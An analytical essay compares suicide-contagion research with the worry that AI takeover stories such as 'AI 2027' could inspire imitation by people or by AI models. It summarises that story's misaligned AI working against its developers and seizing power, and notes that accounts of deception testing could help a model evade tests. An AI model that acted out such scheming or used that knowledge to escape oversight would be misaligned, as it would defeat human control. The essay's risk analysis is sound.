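# Media contagion research and reporting guidelines as models for AI takeover scenarios

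## What media contagion is and why it is raised about AI takeover stories

Media contagion occurs when publicity for a harmful act leads to more acts of the same kind. Researchers have looked for it most often in suicide, and also in terrorism and mass shootings. Their findings inform reporting guidelines, which are recommendations, usually voluntary, on how to cover such acts without encouraging imitation. More recently, some writers have raised a similar worry about detailed forecasts and stories in which AI systems seize power from humans.

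Much of the evidence concerns suicide. Anyone who is having suicidal thoughts, or is worried about someone else, can call or text 988 in the United States and Canada, or call 116 123 in the United Kingdom and Ireland. Elsewhere, a local crisis line or the emergency services can help.

### The novel behind the name

In 1774 Johann Wolfgang von Goethe published *The Sorrows of Young Werther*, a novel about a young man who loves a woman engaged to someone else and ends his own life. It became a bestseller. Readers dressed like the hero, and some cities banned the book after reports that a few readers had also copied his suicide.

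It is unclear how many people did so. Domaradzki (2021), in *The Werther Effect, the Papageno Effect or No Effect?*, writes of numerous suicides across Europe, but the documented evidence is more limited. *The 'Werther Effect' of Goethe's Werther* (2023) describes a search of digitized German, Austrian and Swiss newspapers that found eight cases earlier scholars had missed, spread over more than a century. The search also found far more articles about a Werther epidemic than about individual deaths in one. Reliable suicide statistics for the period do not exist, so nobody can check whether the rate rose.

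The term "Werther effect" dates from 1974, when the American sociologist David Phillips reported in *The Influence of Suggestion on Suicide* that suicides in Britain and the United States increased immediately after newspapers publicized a suicide. The increase was larger when the suicide received more publicity, and it occurred mainly where the story was published. These two patterns are harder to explain as coincidence than the increase alone. The term now covers any increase in suicides after media portrayals of suicide. The opposite, a decrease in suicides or suicidal thinking after media stories of people coping with a crisis, is called the Papageno effect, after a character in Mozart's *The Magic Flute* whom three boys talk out of suicide.

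### Three claims that people run together

Media contagion occurs when publicity raises the number of acts such as suicides, so that some happen that otherwise would not have. A copycat act is a single act modelled on a publicized one. Someone who dies with a copy of *Werther* on the table may have copied the book, but that death doesn't show whether the overall number of suicides changed. Publicity can also change the form of acts without changing their number, if more people choose the publicized method, place or target.

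For example, a country might have 100 attacks of some kind every year. If a notorious case leads 30 of the next year's attackers to pick the same sort of target, but the total stays at 100, there have been up to 30 copycat acts and no media contagion. The French sociologist Émile Durkheim took roughly this view of suicide in 1897. According to Domaradzki, he accepted that some individuals are open to suggestion but did not believe that imitation was common enough to affect a society's suicide rate, so he thought it useless to stop newspapers from printing suicide stories.

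Researchers have not always distinguished clusters of suicides from suicides that influence one another. Cheng, Li and colleagues (2014), in *Suicide Contagion*, reviewed 340 publications and found that a fifth used "contagion" simply to mean that cases had occurred close together, while another 11% gave no clear definition. Calling a cluster "contagion" is circular because it assumes that one person influenced another, when a run of suicides in one institution may instead result from poor management there.

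Resemblance between two acts misleads people just as easily. In 2002 a Texas jury convicted a mother of killing her children after the prosecution suggested that she had followed the plot of a television episode. The state's expert had testified that the episode aired shortly before the killings, but no such episode existed. An appeals court reversed the conviction in 2005, and a second jury found her not guilty by reason of insanity. Mohiyeddini (2026), in *When severe violence becomes a script*, uses the case to argue that resemblance is weak evidence of influence. Stronger evidence would be a dated change in someone's searches, plans or messages after they encountered the story that their earlier condition does not explain.

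Mohiyeddini also borrows a distinction from the criminologist Surette: publicized crimes rarely act as triggers that create a motive, and more often act as rudders that steer people who already have one. If so, changes of form should be fairly common and changes in number harder to find. I would not lean on this too heavily for suicide, where

 the totals themselves go up after heavy coverage. Surette's evidence comes from offenders, and Mohiyeddini's own model covers one rare kind of killing.

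Almost no one who sees such coverage acts on it. The concern is about susceptible readers, the small minority whose existing state means a story could affect what they do. For suicide, the World Health Organization's guide for journalists, *Preventing suicide* (2023), includes in this group young people, people with mental health conditions, people with a history of suicidal behaviour and people who have lost someone to suicide.

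### How publicity could have an effect

Prominence is the simplest candidate mechanism, although strictly it amplifies a story's other effects. A story that runs often and conspicuously reaches more susceptible readers and stays with them longer. WHO identifies repeated and high-profile coverage as the kind most strongly associated with imitation.

Readers who share the age, sex or troubles of the person in a story may identify with that person and see the act as an answer to their own situation. Domaradzki calls this horizontal identification, as opposed to vertical identification, in which people imitate someone famous or admired.

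A report can also teach a method, or merely bring one to mind at a vulnerable moment, which *Patterns of suicide mortality in England and Wales* describes as raising the method's "cognitive availability". If this happens, acts by the publicized method should increase more than acts by other methods.

Fame or attention can also act as a reward. An attacker who expects wide coverage has a reason to attack that would not exist if the press stayed silent. This attacker does not need to resemble any earlier one, because earlier coverage only has to show how much attention an attack can bring.

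Finally, a story may make an act seem normal. Cheng and colleagues trace one version of this idea to Wheeler, a psychologist writing in the 1960s. Wheeler described a person who is already inclined to do something but holds back because of an inner restraint. Seeing someone else do it without being punished weakens that restraint.

A front-page report on a celebrity's suicide can involve several of these at once, which makes them hard to separate in the data. They still need separating because they support different rules, and following one rule doesn't achieve the aim of another. For example, a report that leaves out the method can still add to a person's fame by naming them.

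### A small example of the statistics

Suppose arsonists set 200 fires in a region during the four weeks before newspapers heavily cover one fire, and 230 during the four weeks after. A before-and-after study compares the two periods by dividing the later rate by the earlier one. The result, called the rate ratio, is 230/200 = 1.15 here, or 15% more fires. A ratio of 1 would mean no change.

Counts like these vary by chance even when newspapers print nothing, so researchers put a confidence interval around the ratio. A 95% interval comes from a procedure that would capture the true ratio in about 95 of 100 repetitions of the study. For two counts *a* and *b* over equal periods, a common approximation finds the interval's limits by dividing and multiplying the ratio by exp(1.96 × √(1/*a* + 1/*b*)). In the example, that factor is about 1.21, which gives an interval from 0.95 to 1.39. The interval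 includes 1, so the figures are compatible with no effect. With ten times as many fires, 2,000 and 2,300, the ratio is the same but the interval narrows to between 1.08 and 1.22. This is why researchers pool many events. For suicide after extensive reporting, one pooled estimate of the ratio is 1.13.

The formula assumes that the fires are independent. Contagion would violate that assumption, and the real uncertainty would then be larger than the formula gives.

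Even a narrow interval does not establish a cause. A dry month could produce the same ratio, and so could a wave of fires that had already started and attracted reporters. Experiments would help, but *A Longitudinal Dynamic perspective on quality in journalism* (2023) notes that they are very rare in research on the Werther effect for ethical reasons. Most of the evidence comes from before-and-after comparisons and surveys.

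### Takeover scenarios and the worry about them

A takeover scenario is a published narrative, presented as forecast or fiction, in which AI systems seize power from humans. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, released a widely read example, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025). *AI 2027* follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems do more and more of the company's research. China steals a copy of one of these systems. In the autumn of 2027, researchers find signs that a newer system, Agent-4, is working against them.

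Agent-4 is misaligned, meaning that it pursues ends, or uses means, that its developers and users did not intend. In the story, training rewarded success at difficult tasks and could check honesty only within a narrow range, so Agent-4 came to value success and its own influence, and to treat other principles as obstacles. After a leak to the press, a committee of company and government officials must decide whether to slow down. The story then splits into two endings. In the "race" ending, AI systems come to control nearly everything and kill almost all humans in 2030. In the "slowdown" ending, the company changes course and people keep control, with a good deal of luck.

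*AI 2027* calls itself "not a recommendation or exhortation" and gives predictive accuracy as its goal. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland says that a scenario feels more pressing than an abstract argument and is more compelling to read. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote several drafts to make them more engaging, and the response exceeded the team's median expectation. These are good reasons to write a story, but they also make the comparison with contagion research natural, because a vivid and widely repeated narrative is more likely to reach and move a susceptible reader.

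Some of the scenario's detail goes beyond what its authors firmly believe. Lifland puts the chance that a misaligned AI would kill all humans below 50%, and the team added the second ending partly so that readers would not think it too confident. Progress has also been slower than forecast. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) put progress on the scenario's quantitative measures at roughly 65% of the predicted pace, and a July 2026 update raised the figure to about 75%. In the team's next scenario, *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026), governments delay superintelligence until 2040. The team presents this scenario as a recommendation and explicitly not a prediction.

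One worry is that people may act on AI takeover stories. Tech Policy Press' *Less apocalyptic rhetoric can help mitigate anti tech violence* argues that apocalyptic talk about AI may be worsening political violence against the technology industry, because people who expect a catastrophe tolerate more risk and become more willing to take extreme action to prevent it. Someone who attacked an AI company out of fear after reading *AI 2027* would not be imitating anyone in it, so the attack would not be media contagion in the strict sense. News coverage of the attack could still lead others to copy it, which would be media contagion.

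The worry also extends to the models themselves. Developers first train a model to predict a very large body of text (pretraining), which teaches it to continue text in the manner of many different authors and characters. They then train it to behave as an assistant (post-training). Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* describes the fear that a prompt resembling a story about a scheming machine could lead a model to play that part. Alexander Turner, a Google DeepMind researcher who studies the question, calls the problem "pretty hypothetical" but thinks the mechanism is probably real. *AI 2027* similarly suggests that a model's ability to simulate authors explains why science-fiction tropes turn up in actual AI behaviour.

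The AI Futures Project is still not convinced that it should stop writing takeover scenarios. Its *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* argues that post-training matters more than pretraining, and that one more story adds almost nothing to the thousands that already exist. A footnote gives a possible exception: if the scenario proved eerily accurate, an AI might identify itself with the AI in it, much as human readers can identify with people in stories.

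### Where the comparison with news reports breaks down

Unlike a report of a suicide or a shooting, *AI 2027* describes an event that has not happened, and its perpetrator is a machine, Agent-4. Human readers cannot do what Agent-4 does, and they more naturally identify with its victims. If they turn violent, they will probably think of it as defence. There is also no living perpetrator for publicity to reward, although a person who attacks an AI laboratory could still want fame.

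The media contagion analogy fits a model more closely in some respects. The model is an AI system, like the character in the story. Practical information may also matter, since published accounts of how researchers test for deception could help a model evade the tests. It is much more doubtful that anything like the reward of fame could influence a model.

The evidence also has to differ. There have been no AI takeovers, so researchers cannot calculate a rate ratio for them and have to count other things, such as attacks on AI companies or misbehaviour by models in tests. Those who study the effect on models do have one advantage over suicide researchers, because they can train two copies of a model on different stories and compare their behaviour.

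## Suicide reports: fame, resemblance and detail about method

Suicide is the only subject in contagion research with large and fairly reliable numbers. Official statistics give the month or day of each death, the person's age and sex, and the method, so researchers can detect an increase of even a few per cent. Anyone who finds the subject distressing can call or text 988 in the United States and Canada, call 116 123 in the United Kingdom and Ireland, or contact a local crisis line elsewhere.

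### Front-page deaths from 1947 to 1967

Phillips checked whether more Americans than expected died by suicide in the month after the *New York Times* reported a suicide on its front page. For the expected number, he averaged the counts for the same month one year earlier and one year later. For a story that ran on 1 November 1965, he averaged the 1,639 suicides in November 1964 and the 1,665 in November 1966 to get 1,652. The actual figure for November 1965 was 1,710. Comparing the same month in different years controls for seasonal variation, and using a year on either side controls for a steady trend.

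The count exceeded the expected figure in 26 of 33 comparisons. If the stories made no difference, each comparison would be like a coin toss, and a set of 33 tosses produces 26 or more heads about seven times in 10,000.

The timing of the deaths is also consistent with contagion. When a story ran in the first half of a month, 98% of the extra deaths across that month and the next fell in the month of the story. When it ran in the second half, only 47% did, and the rest came the following month. This pattern would be unlikely if a wave of suicides had already begun and reporters had then noticed it.

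Phillips also tested rival explanations. If grief for an admired person leads people to suicide, suicides should also rise after presidents die. They were above the expected number after five of eight presidents' deaths and below it after three, about what chance would produce, although eight cases are too few to settle much. Durkheim had argued that suggestion could at most hasten suicides that would have happened anyway. If so, a dip should follow the increase, but Phillips found none in the next few months. He admitted that this test would miss suicides hastened by a longer period.

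Monthly totals can't rule out that some of the extra deaths came before the story. Bollen and Phillips (1982), in *Imitative Suicides*, used daily figures instead. They found that American suicides rose after heavily publicized stories on the television evening news, not before them, and that the effect was probably over within ten days.

### What the pooled studies show

A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies into one estimate, giving more weight to the more precise ones. Niederkrotenthaler, Braun and colleagues (2020), in *Association between suicide reporting in the media and suicide*, looked for studies that counted deaths before and after non-fictional reports, with a follow-up of two months or less. They kept 31. They judged none of these to be at low risk of bias, and used the 20 at moderate risk for their main results:

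| Outcome | Studies | Rate ratio | 95% interval | Median follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All suicides after reports of a celebrity's suicide | 14 | 1.13 | 1.08 to 1.18 | 28 days |
| Suicides by the celebrity's method, where reports gave it | 11 | 1.30 | 1.18 to 1.44 | 28 days |
| All suicides, for each extra article about suicide of any kind | 5 | 1.002 | 0.997 to 1.008 | 1 day |

An increase of 13% is large for a whole population. The paper compares it with the 2009 financial crisis, which coincided with a 6% increase in suicides, though over a longer period.

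The results of the 14 celebrity studies vary far more than chance would explain. I², which estimates how much of the variation between studies reflects real differences rather than chance, was 83.5%. It therefore makes little sense to treat 13% as a constant that applies to any celebrity anywhere, and the authors do not do so.

Some of the variation seems to depend on who died. The increase was 17% (interval 12% to 23%) after the suicides of entertainers and 8% (4% to 12%) after those of politicians and other public figures. Studies of a single celebrity also found 17%, and studies of several found 8%, because researchers who write about one death usually choose an entertainer's. The larger figure may reflect public affection for entertainers whom people felt they knew. It may also reflect researchers' habit of studying deaths that seemed to have had an effect.

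### People who were not famous

The ratio of 1.002 comes from five studies that examined what happened over the next day or week for each additional article about suicide. They counted articles of every kind, including reports of celebrity deaths and more general discussion, so the ratio is not specific to reports about people without fame. Four of the five studies come from Taiwan and Hong Kong.

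The figure doesn't rule out much either. If the effects of articles multiply, a ratio of 1.002 per article would correspond to about 2% more suicides for ten extra articles, and the top of the interval would allow 8%. Harmful articles and protective ones (the Papageno effect) may also cancel out in the average.

Other evidence suggests that fame strengthens contagion but isn't necessary for it. Most of the people in Phillips's sample were not widely known before they died. *Clustering of teenage suicides after television news stories about suicide* (1986) covers 38 news or feature stories on American national television. In the week after these stories, 1,666 teenagers died by suicide, 7% more than the 1,555 expected.

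The Wilson Quarterly's *Coverage that Kills* summarizes research in which local newspapers and local news programmes accounted for virtually all of the increase in suicides, and national television news for none of it. A death in one's own town may matter for reasons unrelated to fame, such as knowing the street or the school.

### One actor's death in several countries

After an internationally popular American actor and comedian died by suicide in August 2014, researchers ran nearly the same analysis in several countries. This is about as close as the field gets to repeating an experiment.

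Fink, Santaella-Tenorio and Keyes (2018), in *Increase in suicides the months after the death…*, fitted a statistical model to monthly US suicide counts from January 1999 to July 2014. They used it to forecast 16,849 suicides from August to December 2014, but 18,690 occurred, an excess of 1,841. They report this as a 9.85% increase, but they calculated that percentage by dividing the excess by the observed deaths. The increase relative to the forecast was 10.9%.

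The model that gave an expected figure of 3,586 for August 2014 also forecast the last five months of 2013 well. Phillips's older method of averaging two years gives a higher expected figure, 3,746, but the actual count was 4,003, so a sizeable excess remains with either method.

The monthly suicide counts stayed near the top of the forecast range throughout 2015, although an effect of news coverage ought to fade. Part of the excess may therefore come from a slower rise in American suicides that happened to begin around the same time. Fink and colleagues accept that they cannot attribute the excess deaths to the actor's death with certainty.

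Similar studies found increases of about 10% in Canada and Australia. *Patterns of suicide mortality in England and Wales* reports 2,051 suicides in the same five months, 5% more than the 1,949 expected, but the difference was not statistically significant.

The British study offers several explanations for the difference, which it describes as speculative. The actor may have meant less to British audiences: one of his best-known films took $0.84 per head of population in the United States and Canada and $0.55 in the United Kingdom. However, British obituaries said he had been popular for decades. British newspapers may have shown more restraint, but other journalists strongly criticized them at the time, and suicides rose in Canada and Australia even though reporting there had improved. Middle-aged men may have had better access to help in Britain, where they were already a priority for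 suicide prevention. People aged 40 to 49 were the only age group with fewer suicides than expected, which is consistent with this explanation but does not prove it. Coroners may also have recorded some suicides under other headings.

England and Wales also have far fewer suicides than the United States, so the forecasts are less precise. This explanation deserves at least as much weight. The forecast range for October 2014 was 355 to 435 suicides, about 10% either side of its midpoint, while the American range for August was about 5% either side. A 10% increase in a single month would be easy to miss in the British data. The British result is compatible with no effect, and probably also with an effect not much smaller than the American one.

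A clearer null result comes from the Seattle area, where suicides barely changed after a famous rock singer's death in 1994. Fink and colleagues suggest that restrained reporting and consistent messages about prevention may have helped. They also note that the Seattle study could not show what happened elsewhere in the country.

### Resemblance to the person who died

Phillips predicted in 1974 that if people's identification with the person who died explains the increase in suicides, the increase should be concentrated among people who share that person's sex, age or situation. He left this for others to test.

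The best test comes from South Korea, where Ha and Yang (2021), in *The Werther effect of celebrity suicides*, combined daily records of 189,985 suicides between 2005 and 2018 with the dates of 13 celebrity suicides that each drew more than 300 online news articles. Suicides were 16.4% above the expected number one day after the report and 28.8% above it on the fourth day. The average increase over ten days was 19.3%, or about seven more deaths a day in a country that averaged 37.

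Ha and Yang report the 16.4% figure in their abstract, but it is the least certain of these estimates. It is significant only at the 10% level, and its standard error implies a 95% interval for the ratio of roughly 0.99 to 1.37. The ten-day average is much more precise, with an interval of roughly 1.14 to 1.24.

Over the ten days, suicides rose by 33% among women and 12.5% among men. Both sexes responded more strongly when the celebrity was of their own sex, though the difference was large for women and small for men. Suicides rose by 34% among people aged 10 to 29 and did not rise among those over 70. Resemblance may not be the cause of the age pattern, since young people probably follow entertainers more closely and see more of the coverage. The result for sex is harder to explain this way, because the same women responded differently to the deaths of male and female celebrities.

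Fu and Chan (2013), in *A Study of the Impact of Thirteen Celebrity Suicides*, also found this pattern in weekly Korean figures for 2003 to 2009. When a celebrity's suicide was followed by a clear increase, the extra deaths were mostly among people of the same sex or a similar age. Testing many groups can produce a pattern by chance, so Fu and Chan used a significance threshold of 0.4% for each group instead of the usual 5%. The increase among people of both the same sex and the same age met that threshold.

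The American figures from 2014 fit the resemblance hypothesis less well. Fink and colleagues say that the excess was greatest among people of the actor's sex and a similar age. Most of the extra deaths were among men, but so are most suicides. Suicides were 10.7% above the forecast for men and 10.0% above it for women. The actor was 63, but the increase was about 9% among people aged 60 and over, compared with about 15% among those aged 30 to 44 and about 21% among teenagers, although the teenage numbers are small.

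The Korean evidence supports identification with someone of the same sex, but the American evidence gives it little support. Perhaps millions of people of all ages felt attached to the American actor without resembling him. That would be vertical identification, and it would fit the larger effect for entertainers, but these studies didn't measure what readers felt.

### How much coverage there was

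Phillips found larger increases in suicides after stories that stayed longer on the front page of the *New York Daily News*. The average was 25 extra deaths after stories that the paper left off its front page, 29 after one day there, 35 after two days, 83 after three and 198 after four. The probability of five groups falling into this order by chance is 1 in 120. But the two-day and three-day groups contain two stories each, and the four-day group contains only one, about a film star, so nearly all of the upward trend depends on a few stories.

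Later studies also found larger effects after heavier coverage. Among American teenagers, suicides increased more when more television networks carried a story. Ha and Yang found stronger effects after the seven deaths with more than 1,200 articles than after the six with fewer.

These comparisons make it hard to separate the effect of coverage from the effect of readers' attachment, because editors give the most space to the people their readers care about most. A better test would compare places where people saw more or less coverage of the same death.

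In Austria in 2004, Etzersdorfer, Voracek and Sonneck studied the death of a hotel owner, to which one newspaper had devoted what Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues call an "extraordinary series of reports". The increase in imitative suicides was larger where the newspaper had more readers. This is a dose-response relationship, which epidemiologists look for when they suspect a cause. Regions where a newspaper sells well may differ from others in many ways, but those differences could explain the result only if they began to matter when the reports appeared. The hotel owner was also known only locally, so international stardom cannot explain the result.

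Phillips had made a similar comparison between countries. When a suicide made the front page in New York but not the front page of the London *Daily Mirror*, suicides in England and Wales were on average 2.7% below expectation. After the two stories that the *Mirror* also put on its front page, they were 13.5% above expectation. The difference is large, but the second figure is based on only two stories.

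The amount of coverage alone does not predict whether suicides will increase. An actress's death in March 2009 had the most coverage in Fu and Chan's sample, with 2,526 news stories in a week, but no significant increase in suicides followed. A significant increase did follow a death in 2005 that had 718 stories. Fu and Chan suggest that reports linking the actress's death to a scandal may have discouraged people from identifying with her. This may be right, but they proposed it after seeing the result.

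### What information about the method adds

The pooled increase of 30% in suicides by the reported method is larger than the 13% increase in all suicides, but the second figure includes the deaths counted in the first. If the method accounts for 30% of a country's suicides, a 30% increase in those deaths raises the total by 9%. Suicides by other methods would then account for only the remaining 4 percentage points of the increase.

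After the actor's death in 2014, the increase in suicides was even more concentrated in the method the actor had used. In the United States, suicides by that method were 32% above the forecast, and suicides by all other methods combined were 3% above it. In South Korea, after nine deaths by one method, suicides by that method rose by an average of 43% over ten days, while suicides by other methods did not rise significantly.

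These figures are also evidence on whether publicity changes the number of suicides or only the method. If people who were going to die anyway had switched to the publicized method, suicides by other methods should have fallen by about as much as suicides by this one rose. In the American data they did not fall at all, which counts against a simple switch, at least over five months.

A rise in suicides by the method a celebrity used does not show that the printed detail was responsible. Someone who identifies with the celebrity may copy everything about the death, and may learn the method from a friend or a search engine even if newspapers leave it out. A proper test would compare reports that gave the method with otherwise similar reports that did not. Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues could not do this because none of the studies they pooled had assessed the reports against the guidelines.

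The spread of a previously rare method is better evidence of influence. In parts of Asia, heavy coverage of deaths by one such method preceded its wider use. Fu and Chan cite a study from Taiwan that found more deaths by the method after extensive reporting of a singer's suicide. In South Korea, the method was uncommon until September 2008, when news outlets published 2,290 stories in a week about an actor's death by it. A later Korean study described the method's rapid spread between 2007 and 2011.

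Suppose 1,000 people die by suicide in a country each month, two of them by a rare method. Chance alone will often move the total by 50 or 60 in either direction, and a recession can move it further, so an extra 18 deaths would be hard to detect in the total. But if all 18 were by the rare method, its monthly count would rise from two to 20, which almost never happens by chance. A recession gives people no reason to prefer one method, and they can't choose a method they have never heard of until somebody tells them about it.

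Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues left out 19 papers on emerging methods because a ratio calculated from almost no earlier deaths can be enormous and would distort an average, and because these studies usually followed events for longer than two months. The 30% figure therefore excludes what may be the most dramatic cases.

A new method is mainly evidence of influence on how people die by suicide, since all 18 people in the example might otherwise have used another method. Fu and Chan found no increase in total suicides after the Korean actor's death. They estimated 23 fewer that week, with an interval from 64 fewer to 17 more. They could not estimate the change in suicides by the method used, because there had been too few earlier cases for their model. People also learn about methods outside newspapers, and online forums or conversation may spread that knowledge further after the first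 reports.

Of the mechanisms that could explain the Werther effect, the spread of practical knowledge depends least on how a reader feels about the person who died. A reader can learn about a method without admiring or resembling that person, so this mechanism is also the easiest to imagine operating through a story about a machine.

### Testing the causal claim

The economy is an obvious confounder. A downturn could lead both to the suicides of prominent people and to more suicides in general, without either affecting the other. The largest increase in Fu and Chan's data, 149 extra deaths in a week, came in October 2008, during a global financial crisis. They adjusted for unemployment, but unemployment figures lag behind a downturn and may not reflect the first shock.

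Ha and Yang did more than most to rule out other causes. They adjusted for share prices, growth, unemployment, divorce and the weather. They found no increase in suicides in the ten days before the celebrity suicides, and none when they moved the dates by 30, 60 or 90 days. Leaving out any one celebrity changed the results little. Suicides also did not rise after the deaths of ten celebrities from illness or accidents, some of which received very heavy coverage. Together with Phillips's eight presidents, this makes grief a poor explanation. Financial crises could explain these results only if they repeatedly struck within days of celebrity suicides but not of other celebrity deaths.

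How researchers choose their cases is a more serious problem. A death that nobody connected with later suicides is less likely to be studied. Fu and Chan therefore searched the archives of major Korean broadcasters and newspapers for every entertainer's suicide. They found 13 and counted three in the same week as one incident, leaving 11. Suicides rose significantly after only three of these. Ha and Yang set out to study heavily covered deaths, and their list includes all three of those incidents but only two of the other eight. Their 19% figure therefore does not describe what follows a typical celebrity suicide.

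Three out of 11 is weaker evidence against the theory than it seems, because Fu and Chan's method could detect only large increases. South Korea had about 235 suicides a week in those years, and an increase had to exceed about 40 deaths, or 17%, to be detected. The method would usually have missed an increase of 13%. Their 11 estimates average roughly 25 extra deaths in the week, or 11%, which is close to the pooled figure. Without one extraordinary week in October 2008, however, the average falls to about 5%.

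Journals publish positive results more readily than null ones, so the 13% estimate may be too high. When Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues plotted the celebrity studies by effect size and precision, studies with small or null effects seemed to be missing, and a formal test for this asymmetry was significant (p = 0.01). The estimate fell to 10% when the team added weaker studies it had excluded, and also when it instead kept only one of the three studies of the actor's death in 2014. Neither change corrects for unpublished studies, so the true average may be lower still. The asymmetry did not appear in the results for suicides by the same method, so the 30% estimate seems somewhat more reliable.

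Reanalysis has also weakened older results. In 2005 the psychologist James Hittner reanalyzed the data from two classic articles, correcting for the correlation between expected and observed numbers of suicides, which earlier studies had not accounted for. He then found only partial support for the Werther effect.

In the same year, Stack's *Suicide in the media* reviewed findings from 55 studies, of which only 36% showed an apparent effect. That percentage is a poor guide to the size of the effect, since small studies often miss real effects. Studies of stories that presented suicide in a negative light were 99% less likely to find copycat deaths, and studies of television stories were 79% less likely to find them than studies of other stories. The way a report portrays suicide may therefore matter as much as how many people see it.

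Some of the extra deaths may also be suicides that would have happened later anyway. Fu and Chan suspect this happened after October 2008, because when another singer died that December, suicides fell among people of the same sex and age who used the same method. But Ha and Yang found that suicides averaged 14% above expectation over the 40 days after a celebrity's death, so any compensating dip would usually come later than that.

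Another limitation of all these studies is that they compare totals, which cannot show whether the people who died had seen the coverage. Fu and Chan cite a survey of people who had attempted suicide after a Korean singer's death in January 2007. Of these, 89% had seen reports about the singer, and a quarter of those said that the news had influenced them. People may misjudge their own reasons, especially after a suicide attempt. Still, the singer's death was one of those for which Fu and Chan found no significant increase in the national total, so coverage may affect some people without causing a statistically detectable increase.

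## Fictional deaths and stories of coping

Takeover scenarios are invented, so research on suicide reports is less relevant to them if only real deaths prompt imitation. Werther was a character in a novel, but researchers have since studied mostly real suicides. Domaradzki counted 78 studies of real suicides and 20 of fictional ones, mostly in films and television. Anyone affected by the subject can call or text 988 (United States and Canada), call 116 123 (United Kingdom and Ireland) or contact a local crisis line.

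Fiction has one advantage as evidence: an outside factor such as a recession can't easily explain both the story and the deaths, because broadcasters don't schedule dramas based on expected suicide rates.

### A German series shown twice

In 1981 the German channel ZDF broadcast a six-part weekly series about the suicide of a 19-year-old student. The student died in the first episode, and the other characters spent the rest of the series looking for the reasons. Because the series ran again in 1982, Schmidtke and Häfner (1988), in *The Werther effect after television films*, could compare the two broadcast periods with the periods before, between and after them. Any explanation other than the series has to account for two increases in suicides, each starting when the series did.

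Suicides by the method shown rose by up to 175% among males aged 15 to 19, over periods of up to 70 days after the first episode. The increase was smaller in older groups, and there was none among men over 40 or women over 30. Among males under 30, the increase after each showing also corresponded closely to the size of the audience.

The 175% figure covers only one method of suicide in the group that reacted most strongly, so it doesn't show how much the total number of suicides rose, if it rose at all. Niederkrotenthaler, Kirchner and colleagues (2021), in *Systematic review and meta-analyses of suicidal outcomes following fictional portrayals of suicide*, judged the study to be at serious risk of bias. They fault the weaker studies in their review for problems such as ignoring long-term trends. The repeat broadcast partly answers that criticism, because a steady trend would not rise, fall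 and rise again. The age pattern is also what we would expect if viewers identified with the student.

Studies of American television films gave less consistent results. *The impact of suicide in television movies* (1986) covers four films shown in the New York area. Teenagers made an average of 14 suicide attempts in the two weeks before each film and 22 in the two weeks after, and suicides exceeded the predicted number after three of the four. *Fictional depiction of suicide in television films and imitation effects* covers three films, including two of the same ones, but uses cases from the whole country. It reports no increase in suicides but some support for imitation of the method shown in one film. A widespread effect should be easier to see in a larger sample, so the New York increase may have been local or partly due to chance.

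### An overdose in a hospital drama

For the best-designed of the older studies, *Effects of a drug overdose in a television drama* (1999), Hawton, Simkin and colleagues learned in advance that an episode of the BBC series *Casualty* would show a pilot in his thirties after a serious overdose. They arranged for 49 emergency departments and psychiatric services in the United Kingdom to count overdose patients in the three weeks before and the three weeks after the episode, which aired in November 1996.

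The number of patients was 17% above the earlier level in the first week (interval 7% to 28%) and 9% above it in the second (0% to 19%). By the third week it was back to normal. Deaths from the drug in the episode did not increase, with 34 in the three weeks before and 26 in a comparable period afterwards. Few people die of such overdoses, so these counts are weak evidence on whether the episode affected deaths.

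Hawton and colleagues also asked patients whether they had seen the episode. Almost no study of news reports has asked the equivalent question. Use of the drug featured in the episode doubled among viewers (a rise of 106%, interval 28% to 232%) and changed little among other patients. This is good evidence that the episode influenced the choice of drug.

The same questionnaires make the 17% increase harder to explain. Before the broadcast, 16% of the overdose patients who answered had watched the previous week's episode. In the week after it, 18% had seen the episode with the overdose. If there had been 100 patients a week before, 16 of them viewers, and the 17 extra patients had all been viewers, there would have been 33 viewers among 117 patients, or 28%. The reported 18% would be about 21 viewers, only five more than before.

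Patients' accounts suggest a similar number. Of the 32 viewers interviewed in the first week, a fifth said the episode had influenced their decision, equivalent to about four patients in 117. Perhaps the true effect was closer to 5% than to 17%. The episode may also have reached people through conversation, or the questionnaires may have missed many viewers, since only about half the patients at the participating hospitals completed one.

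The pilot's age fits the resemblance hypothesis better than his sex does. Overdoses of the drug shown in the episode rose most among people aged 25 to 34. But the overall increase was, if anything, larger among women, who were also more likely to watch *Casualty*.

### A series released all at once

On 31 March 2017 Netflix released all 13 episodes of *13 Reasons Why*, in which a 17-year-old girl leaves recordings for the people she blames for her suicide. Suicide prevention organizations objected that the series showed the method explicitly, made asking for help look futile and suggested that a suicide could have good effects on others.

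Two teams then analysed American death records. *Association of Increased Youth Suicides in the United States* (Niederkrotenthaler, Stack and colleagues, 2019) examined the three months when people were discussing the series on social media. *Association Between the Release of Netflix's 13 Reasons Why and Suicide Rates* (Bridge, Greenhouse and colleagues, 2020) estimated the change in the first month. Both studies adjusted for the season and the existing upward trend.

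| Study | Ages and period | All | Boys | Girls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues | 10 to 19, April to June 2017 | +13% (6% to 21%) | +12% (3% to 22%) | +22% (7% to 36%) |
| Bridge and colleagues | 10 to 17, April 2017 | +29% (9% to 53%) | +35% (12% to 64%) | +15% (−11% to 50%) |

Neither team found an increase among older people. Bridge and colleagues also tracked homicides, to check for a general disturbance in young people's lives, and found no change.

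Bridge and colleagues expected a larger effect on girls because the main character is a girl, and were surprised to find a significant increase only among boys. The intervals for the two sexes overlap so much that their data can't show which sex reacted more.

They also estimated 195 additional deaths between April and December, with an interval from 168 to 222. That interval is too narrow. It matches the interval for a simple count of 195, but the figure is the difference between roughly 1,350 actual deaths and a forecast. Chance alone can move a total of 1,350 by about 72 in either direction, and errors in the forecast add to the uncertainty.

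Romer (2020), in *Reanalysis of the Bridge et al. study of suicide*, found the same increase among boys in April, but also one just as large in March, before the series came out. The suicide rate among young men had risen by 20% between 2016 and 2017, which Romer thought was too much to blame on one television series. The estimate of 195 deaths was based on a forecast that included no rise for the year, so it probably counted some deaths that were part of the longer trend. For girls, Romer found a small increase only in April, and it was not statistically significant.

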